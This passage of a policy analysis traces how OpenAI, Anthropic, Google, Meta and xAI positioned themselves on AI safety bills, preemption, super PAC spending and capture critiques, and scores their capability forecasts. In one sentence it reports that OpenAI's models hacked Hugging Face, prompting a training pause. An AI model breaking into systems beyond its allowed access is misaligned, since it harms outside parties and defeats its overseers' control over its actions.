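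Even so, "helped to pass" is generous. Soon after the legislature's vote, Clark wrote that key definitions were unclear and that the bill was "a real risk to smaller companies", although it applied only above the $100 million threshold. His published concerns did not include the ban on dangerous releases, but that same month Amodei argued that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, and the ban went well beyond that. A year later Amodei was asking for government to have the power to block releases, though Anthropic had not supported the state bill, which contained a similar safeguard, when the legislature passed it.

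Google and Meta left most of the public argument about RAISE to trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents both, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include Meta, called the obligations "unworkable" and said they would disproportionately curb open-source development. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, also opposed the June version. When Hochul signed the rewrite, Tech:NYC (2025) called its alignment with California's law "a positive step".

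The Future of Life Institute says Meta opposed RAISE "through multiple affiliated groups", but none of the letters it cites came from Meta itself.

OpenAI supported the signed version too. Lehane called the combination of New York's and California's laws "a big step in the right direction", but still preferred a single national standard.

### Rival bills in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. This included cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have needed a public safety plan, but the bill had no way to enforce this, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest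 battleground* (2026).

OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still allowing people and businesses to use the technology. That is doubtful, because developers have a reason to prevent disasters they expect to pay for, and the bill would have removed much of that reason. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which would have required companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection and set up a system for reporting incidents.

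A month later, both companies supported SB 315. The bill requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, and report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is a risk of death or serious injury. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill in a press statement and that an Anthropic lobbyist told a state Senate committee that the company supported it. Anthropic also backed a stricter House bill that covered chatbots used by children.

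Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It was the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI had therefore accepted a duty that neither California nor New York imposes. But the audit checks whether a company complies with the law, so a company could pass it and still release a dangerous model.

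### Preemption and the moratorium on state laws

In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without creating a federal safety standard to replace them. Transformer cited a *Financial Times* report that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already asked for relief from state laws in their filings that March.

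Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Amodei called it too blunt. He proposed a national transparency standard and accepted that it could supersede state laws once it existed, so developers would always have faced some binding rule. By November 2026 he wanted states to be free to exceed federal law in most areas.

The Senate removed the moratorium, and a second attempt at preemption also failed in Congress. In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump threatened to sue states and cut their broadband funding over their AI laws. Hochul signed RAISE a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

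In April 2026, OpenAI was still trying to stop states from passing their own AI laws, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). It backed the liability bill in Illinois that same month. Lehane later described OpenAI's approach to the states as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules until Congress turns them into national law.

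This reconciles support for state laws with a preference for one national rule. It also gives OpenAI a reason to resist any state that goes further than the others. Lehane denied that similar laws had to mean "freezing requirements in place", and OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois is some evidence for his view.

### Federal safety bills in autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei called for pacing the frontier, Lehane asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. He wanted common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents, and he urged Congress to act before it adjourned. This was OpenAI's clearest expression of risk urgency to American legislators since Altman's 2023 testimony. It is also a reason to judge the company's November essay, which did not ask for a law, more favorably.

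Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not endorse a federal bill by name. The FRONTIER Act was before Congress by October, but none of the five main developers is known to have endorsed it. Anthropic was circulating its own, weaker draft.

OpenAI did endorse four California bills that day, all of which the legislature had already passed:

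- SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 protects children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise genes, or make the equipment for it, follow federal screening standards.

These measures are useful, but none would stop a frontier developer from releasing a model that had failed a safety test. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities. That reason is plausible, but endorsing a bill after legislators have passed it is less helpful than endorsing it while they are deciding.

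### Positions by company

The table shows each company's own position, with trade groups named separately. "None found" means no clear public position from the company itself.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Lobbied to weaken it | None found | Lobbied to weaken it | Lobbied to weaken it | None found |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter |
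| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed unless amended | Lobbied against it | Musk supported it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Resisted separate state duties; later supportive | Supported | None found | Mild praise after passage | None found |
| RAISE, June 2025 version | None found | Critical | None found; trade groups opposed | None found; trade groups opposed | None found |
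| RAISE, signed version | Supported | Supported | None found; Tech:NYC welcomed it | None found; Tech:NYC welcomed it | None found |
| SB 315, 2026 | Supported, after backing a liability shield | Supported | None found | None found | None found |
| Moratorium and preemption, 2025 | Sought preemption | Opposed the moratorium; accepted preemption by a federal transparency rule | Sought both | Sought both | None found |
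| Federal safety bills, autumn 2026 | Asked for mandatory rules; named no bill | Circulated its own draft | None found | None found | None found |

### Company money and executives' money

Developers and their executives also put money into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Amodei gave $1 million to a rival network, Public First, which favors stronger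 safeguards.

Brockman and Amodei gave their own money, so neither donation commits their company. OpenAI has stated that "no outside political group speaks for" it. Anthropic gave millions of dollars of company money to a nonprofit associated with Public First. It barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The restriction matters, but a gift that covers a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

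Meta's spending is the easiest to attribute because the company set up and funded its own political committees. In 2025 it created two, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and planned to put tens of millions of dollars into each.

An executive's personal donation can still show how seriously they take a danger they have warned about. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 essay on existential risk and its 2026 essay on limiting superintelligence. Between the two essays, he helped pay for a campaign against a politician who had written an AI safety law.

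In November 2025, news broke that Leading the Future would target Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of RAISE who ran for Congress in 2026. The group described the June version of his bill as the kind of state law that would help China win the race for AI leadership. OpenAI praised the signed version in December, but the campaign against Bores went ahead.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

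Leading the Future could claim to have beaten an opponent, but not to have shown that voters dislike AI regulation, since the other side spent nearly twice as much and the winner also favoured AI safety. The attack may have mattered more as a warning to other legislators considering a similar bill.

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in November. It was the industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race. Most Republicans backed by either network lost too. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Democrats won both houses that night, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. The networks had also put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election seats as of late October.

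### Brockman's second $25 million

The super PAC Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, but they never gave the second half. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming a distraction for them. *The New York Times* obtained the message and reported it on 30 September, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

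Brockman's message to staff was about the effect on OpenAI. He did not say he had changed his mind about regulation, though in May he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In July some of them together pledged over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

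Brockman did not publicly announce that he had stopped giving, so legislators did not know that summer. Any pressure they felt from the promise of another $25 million would have lasted until the *Times* report.

### A study of 249 instances of capture

Positions on bills and campaign donations are the visible part of corporate influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage for a wider range of 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, political contributions, hyping technology and playing down risks. Two annotators read each of 100 news articles, and the team recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

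The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They drew 25 at random from their own collection of articles, which they chose for their focus on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. Articles from the researchers' collection averaged 3.2 instances each, and the Reuters stories averaged 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the collection and 3% of the Reuters stories. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 stories as coverage of the four events, which hides this difference.

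Working separately, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their disagreements by discussion and dropped cases where either found the evidence insufficient. This method is reasonable, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

A sample of news stories can show that companies use a tactic, what forms it takes and which arguments accompany it, but not how common it is, because journalists report only what they discover and consider newsworthy. Lobbying, for example, is so routine that Reuters seldom reports it. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in the United States in 2025, about a quarter of the total, according to TechCentral.ie.

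News stories cannot establish that a tactic changed a law, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the ones they used do. Comparing drafts of a bill gives better evidence. The two versions of RAISE show exactly what New York gave up while the industry was lobbying, although the governor may have had other reasons for the changes.

The study provides little evidence about safety rules in particular. It counts disputes over copyright, privacy and competition law, and it includes companies such as Apple and Amazon. Its Reuters sample also ends in March 2025, before legislators passed SB 53, RAISE or SB 315.

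### Whose conduct matched their warnings?

Anthropic's conduct matched its warnings most closely in 2025, when it supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, and in 2026, when it supported SB 315. In each case it took a public position while legislators could still change their minds. Its conduct matched less closely in 2024, when it gave SB 1047 only hesitant approval, and least closely in June 2025, when Clark criticised RAISE, and in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government act only against imminent disasters.

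From its European lobbying in 2023 until at least August 2025, OpenAI's conduct did not match its warnings. Its leaders had said that AI might threaten human existence, yet the company resisted rules much milder than the licence Altman had proposed. This began to change in December 2025, when OpenAI supported the signed version of RAISE, but in April 2026 it backed the liability shield. From May 2026, when it accepted compulsory audits in Illinois, its positions on legislation fit its warnings much better. No vote in Congress has yet tested OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules.

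Among the companies whose leaders warned of extinction, Google has the widest gap between that warning and its response to specific rules. Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement, but the company lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, opposed SB 1047 unless amended, and sought federal preemption of state laws. It is not known to have endorsed any American bill that would bind frontier developers. The best evidence against this reading is that Google signed the EU's code of practice. Microsoft proposed licences in 2023 but lobbied for the moratorium on state AI laws two years later.

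Meta fought most of these rules, but its leaders had never claimed to fear a catastrophe, so this was consistent with what they said. Musk has warned about AI for years. In line with those warnings, he supported SB 1047 when the rest of the industry opposed it or hesitated. Before the election that autumn, he also gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump, according to Birhane and colleagues. Trump later tried to override state AI laws, but Musk had many reasons besides AI for the donation.

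## Why might a company stress capability more than danger?

In their 2025 filings, OpenAI and Google wrote at length about how powerful AI would become but asked for no binding rule to contain its dangers. At least five reasons could explain messages like these. More than one can be true of the same company, but they lead to different predictions, so a company's record can be evidence for or against each.

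| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | The company resists rules that delay sales, whoever is in government | Support for a rule that costs it more than its rivals |
| Political feasibility | Its requests grow and shrink with officials' willingness, but always go somewhat further than officials want | Reluctance about a strong bill that legislators are ready to pass |
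| Timing of evidence | Its requests get stronger when evidence of a specific risk does | Weaker requests as evidence mounts |
| Competition | It supports rules that bind every serious rival and refuses to be bound alone | Opposition to a rule that covers all its rivals |
| Fitting the message to the government | Its emphasis changes soon after the government does, and matches what officials already favour | Louder warnings to a government that rejects them |

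### Investors, contracts and the cost of delay

A company that convinces people that powerful AI is near can more easily raise capital, win government contracts and get power stations built. Anthropic has a lot at stake in that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the document the company filed before selling shares to the public and put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue.

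Binding rules are expensive largely because they delay releases. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a developer recoups much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore costs money. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of it. The loss would be smaller if rivals had to wait too, because they would also take longer to catch up.

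Transparency rules burden AI companies much less. When Amodei proposed a national transparency standard in June 2025, he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies without a legal obligation to do so, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Outsiders can therefore infer little about Anthropic's motives from its support for such rules.

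The share document, called the S-1, is a better test because its readers are investors. Anthropic told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But companies can be sued for omitting a serious risk from such a document, so mentioning one is weak evidence of candour. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. By his reading, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A month earlier, Amodei had given that process as a reason to slow down, and the contrast supports the commercial explanation.

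Yet warning of danger has commercial costs too. In the S-1, Anthropic said its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). Some investors may also value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their interests against a public mission (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). If Anthropic cared only about profit, it would have had good reason to say less about danger in 2026 than it did.

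### Amodei's account of his own restraint

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons why Anthropic had earlier asked for so little. The first was political. He and others expected AI to reshape policy as thoroughly as nuclear weapons had, but people who judged it by what it could do at the time saw something more like a consumer app or cryptocurrency. Most policymakers and companies saw no reason to go beyond a hands-off approach. Anthropic therefore concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls, and data about AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that these were not enough but "felt like all that was possible".

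Amodei's second reason was that rules written too early might have missed the real risks. He mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He also drew on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. He wrote that when the company committed to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. Amodei said this was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

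The events of 2026 cannot show which of Amodei's two reasons mattered more, because the evidence of danger and the willingness to act on it appeared together. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. White House officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, and then changed their approach. Anthropic's stronger requests in June fit both reasons.

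March 2025 is a more revealing case because Anthropic had just found worrying improvements in Claude's biological abilities, while Washington had become less receptive to regulation. Anthropic asked for less than it had five months earlier. If its requests had followed the evidence, it should have asked for more, so the political explanation fits this case better.

That explanation fits SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act less well. Legislators passed both, so it is hard to argue that nothing stronger than disclosure was possible, yet Anthropic was hesitant about one and critical of the other. Amodei's worry about premature rules fits those cases better. Together, his two reasons account for most of Anthropic's record, but a company could justify almost any record by switching between two such excuses.

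Neither reason does much to justify OpenAI's 2025 filing, which left out a danger that the company's founders had described in public. Uncertainty about the right rule is a reason not to propose one, but OpenAI could have mentioned the danger without proposing a rule.

### Nobody wants to be bound alone

If a developer accepts a limit that its rivals do not, it may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Mowshowitz found similar reasoning in Anthropic's S-1. The company would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

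Companies hesitate to restrain themselves because they fear that their competitors won't do the same. That fear doesn't explain why they would be quiet about laws, since a law would bind their competitors too. The exception is competition from China, because no American law binds a developer there. OpenAI relied on this argument for much of its 2025 filing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, dismissed the argument when Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September. He told them that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He wrote that they should stop asking the government to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel" and stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. Constantin (2026) quotes the post in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI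 to slow down*.

Sacks had a point about the leading companies. One that is three months ahead can slow down by up to three months and stay in first place, though it would give up sales. Each company could do this on its own, but competition law might forbid the agreement he recommended, so the two could not safely make it without the legal assurance he wanted to deny them.

Companies sometimes hold back alone, even though competition puts them at a disadvantage when they do. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, and Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

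### Speaking to the government in office

Amodei published that statement a week after Sacks, then still in the White House, publicly attacked Anthropic. In it, Amodei praised Vice President Vance's recent remarks on AI and devoted a section to his company's "alignment with the Trump administration". There he listed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and Anthropic's praise for the president's AI Action Plan. Jack Clark also said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

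Anthropic had clearly adjusted its tone to suit the government, but it kept its policy positions. In the same statement, Amodei defended the company's support for SB 53 and its opposition to the moratorium on state laws. He noted that the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, which made his dissent look less like an attack on the president.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, in the same week that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two members of the House released a draft federal bill at about the same time. The timing alone does not show opportunism, because a company that wants to influence a debate will speak up while it is happening. The change in the substance of OpenAI's position since the previous spring is better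 evidence of opportunism.

Other executives changed their minds for a more practical reason. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. When a government intervenes unpredictably, a written rule can be better even for a company that would have preferred no rule.

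In September 2026, Amodei and Altman grew more alarmed in public while President Trump was calling talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax". This is evidence against the idea that companies only tell a government what it wants to hear. However, the two men may have been speaking to a different audience, because the midterm elections were weeks away and a new Congress might be more willing to legislate.

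### Is the alarm the self-serving part?

Some critics think developers instead stress danger, to get rules that hurt their competitors. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

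His economic argument is about fixed costs. Suppose a testing law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but more than 3% for a challenger earning $600 million. The law could therefore protect the large company from the challenger, even though both pay the same amount. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, goes further, arguing that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing.

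Sacks repeated the point on 30 November, after Amodei proposed his five principles for legislation. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Developers well behind the frontier could therefore have to pay for safeguards meant for the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

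The number can fairly be criticized, but Anthropic's June framework also exempted companies with low enough revenue and research spending, regardless of the size of their models. This exemption protects small firms but not a challenger that has just outgrown it, and a fixed cost would help an incumbent most against that kind of challenger.

Capture theorists have some historical support. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson recalls that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The comparison is inexact, because the board's job included deciding who could enter the market, while Amodei's model, the Federal Aviation Administration, checks whether aircraft are safe. But an agency that tests products can still keep newcomers out if its queues are long. Sacks predicted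 such queues when he mocked the proposal as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers.

Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier but doubts that this proves much. San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. The comparison favors Anthropic, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, but it shows that regulation and competition can coexist.

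### Karpf's objection to the leader setting the pace

Dave Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race, and would require other companies to copy tests and audits that Anthropic had already adopted.

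Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would remain independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that the money to pay evaluators similar salaries would come from people invested in Anthropic, and that evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply to work there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

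Requiring evaluators by law, as Amodei wanted, would not by itself make them independent. Anthropic's draft bill in October made the problem worse by letting evaluators certify themselves, without standards or a licence. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock said auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

The draft also fits poorly with the fixed-cost theory. A company that wanted expensive tests to drive out small rivals would be unlikely to write a bill that made tests cheap. It would also want an agency that could block rivals' models quickly, but the draft required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first. These weak provisions suggest that the company was trying to protect itself from regulation, or to get a bill through Congress, more than to use regulation against rivals.

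### Share listings, elections and the replies

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. She answered that both were preparing to sell shares and wanted to achieve political goals before the midterms. Experts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracted from present harms, such as the military use of AI.

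Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true and a good answer to part of the charge. Amodei asked senators for compulsory tests in July 2023, more than three years before the share sale, so the sale cannot explain why he began, though it might explain why he wrote so much in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed instead to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models. The pause is evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but it does not explain why the company's policy requests had changed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which advocates regulation, says public fear of AI has made it untenable for technology executives to oppose every rule, so their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat". This explanation fits OpenAI, which was late to ask for mandatory federal rules,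 better than it fits Anthropic.

Amodei answered the capture charge in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. The company also wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. Amodei said any limit on pace should apply to the very best models and leave other companies free to catch up.

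These are specific claims about the text of laws, so anyone can check them. His 2025 argument that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers is weaker. Start-ups that build products on Claude are customers, but a testing law would mainly burden those that train their own models, which are Anthropic's competitors.

The people arguing about Anthropic's motives have interests of their own. Sacks invests in technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at Greylock, which has invested in the company. Sacks has also been less certain than his slogans, and in March 2026 he allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group.

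### When one act serves both safety and profit

Anthropic's strategy is meant to make safety and commercial success reinforce each other. In his November essay, Amodei described a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safety measure helps Anthropic hire, but that benefit doesn't show why he adopted it.

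A company's motive is hard to infer from what it gains, and self-interest is too easy an explanation. A critic can say that a company kept quiet in 2025 to avoid regulation and raised the alarm in 2026 to shape regulation in its favor. Both may be true, but self-interest explains silence and alarm equally well, so it can't predict either unless the critic says in advance when each should occur.

Karpf's criticism suggests that a company will ask for strict rules when it leads the race, because those rules could then preserve its lead. Anthropic's 2026 requests fit this prediction, but its 2023 request does not, because Amodei asked for compulsory tests when OpenAI was ahead. Sacks's theory implies that Anthropic would oppose exemptions for small companies, but so far it has proposed them.

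### Evidence that would separate the motives

The best evidence that a company is sincere is its support for a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. Anthropic's support for a Massachusetts proposal comes close to this. The proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators to check their models for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supported it in September 2026, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI preferred annual audits like those in Illinois and warned of "fragmented oversight".

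Three evaluations a year would take Anthropic time and money, but its rivals would have to pay for them too. Nine days after the report, Anthropic committed to letting evaluators work inside the company, so it may have expected to pay less than its rivals. The dispute shows that Anthropic will accept a burden its closest competitors reject. It also makes competition among American companies a less likely explanation for OpenAI's and Google's opposition, because the rule would have bound all three.

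Congress could test the accusation of regulatory capture more easily by offering to raise the compute threshold from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁷. Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A company that wanted to burden weaker rivals would object to the change, while one worried about the most capable models would have much less reason to. The worried company might still object honestly, because developers keep finding ways to get dangerous abilities from less computing power. It would then need to show which smaller models worried it and why.

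In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. This could be the strictest test of whether commercial interest explains Anthropic's position, because the developer with the best model for research would lose the most. If Anthropic lobbies for the full wait in an actual bill while it still has the best such model, commercial interest will be a poor explanation. The critics will have the better case if it supports the wait only after a rival overtakes it.

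## Do the inflation and deflation critiques hold up, and can both be true?

A company can tell officials the truth for selfish reasons or mislead them sincerely, so the accuracy of its claims has to be tested separately from its motives. The inflation critique holds that developers' forecasts were wrong and that developers used them to win favours. AI's progress since 2025 has undercut the first charge but doesn't affect the second, because a company can exploit a correct forecast as easily as a false one.

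### How talk of AGI could mislead officials

The AI Now Institute's *AI’s False Gods* (2025) is the fullest statement of the inflation critique, and attacks what the institute calls "the AGI mythology". It argues that companies tell officials AGI is close, and officials come to see it as inevitable because if one company doesn't build it, another will. The government then uses its money and authority to help American firms build it first, and has an excuse to neglect what AI is already doing to people.

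The institute thinks this argument beats all others because nobody has to explain how AGI will deliver the promised benefits. Its example is Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change anyway. By that logic, a government should build data centers faster and hope that AGI solves the problem.

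Officials also have trouble checking whether AGI is near, because developers define it differently. Amodei writes of geniuses in a data center, while OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

The institute cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that AGI was not near. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent. The Reagan administration put $1 billion into the programme, partly out of anxiety about Japan, and it failed to meet its own goals.

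In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) asked why policymakers act as though AGI were imminent. His article appeared six days after OpenAI told the White House that AI was approaching AGI. He thought corporate interests were steering AI research towards strange priorities, such as image generators and personalised chatbots, during crises in public health, climate and democracy.

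### Scoring the forecasts

The survey does not show that the companies' forecasts were wrong, because its question was about a method, not a date. A researcher could doubt that bigger versions of 2025's models would reach AGI and still expect somebody to reach it soon by other means.

Outside forecasts have also moved towards the companies' view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted to earlier dates. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The same researchers put the automation of all human labour at 2116, so a forecast depends heavily on the exact event being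 forecast.

The table scores what developers told officials, or audiences that included many of them, against AI's abilities in December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei to the Senate, July 2023: without safeguards, AI could supply the missing steps for a biological attack in two to three years | July 2025 to July 2026 | Untestable as stated, because developers added safeguards |
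| Anthropic, October 2024: governments should act within eighteen months because serious cyber and weapons risks are close | April 2026 | Borne out for cyberattacks |
| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps all of it in twelve | September 2025; March 2026 | Right direction, too early |
| OpenAI's filing, March 2025: computers overtake people on new tests within one or two years | Continuous | Largely borne out |
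| Anthropic's filing, March 2025: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open, and partly met |
| OpenAI's filing, March 2025: AI is approaching AGI | No date | Cannot be scored |

The deadline Anthropic set in October 2024 holds up best. It ran out in April 2026, the month the company announced Mythos and the software vulnerabilities it had found.

Amodei's prediction about code was the boldest and the least accurate. Nobody has shown that AI wrote 90% of the world's code by September 2025, though by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading developers. Writing code is also a smaller part of a developer's job than it may seem. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin said that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, in a list of criticisms of Anthropic that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

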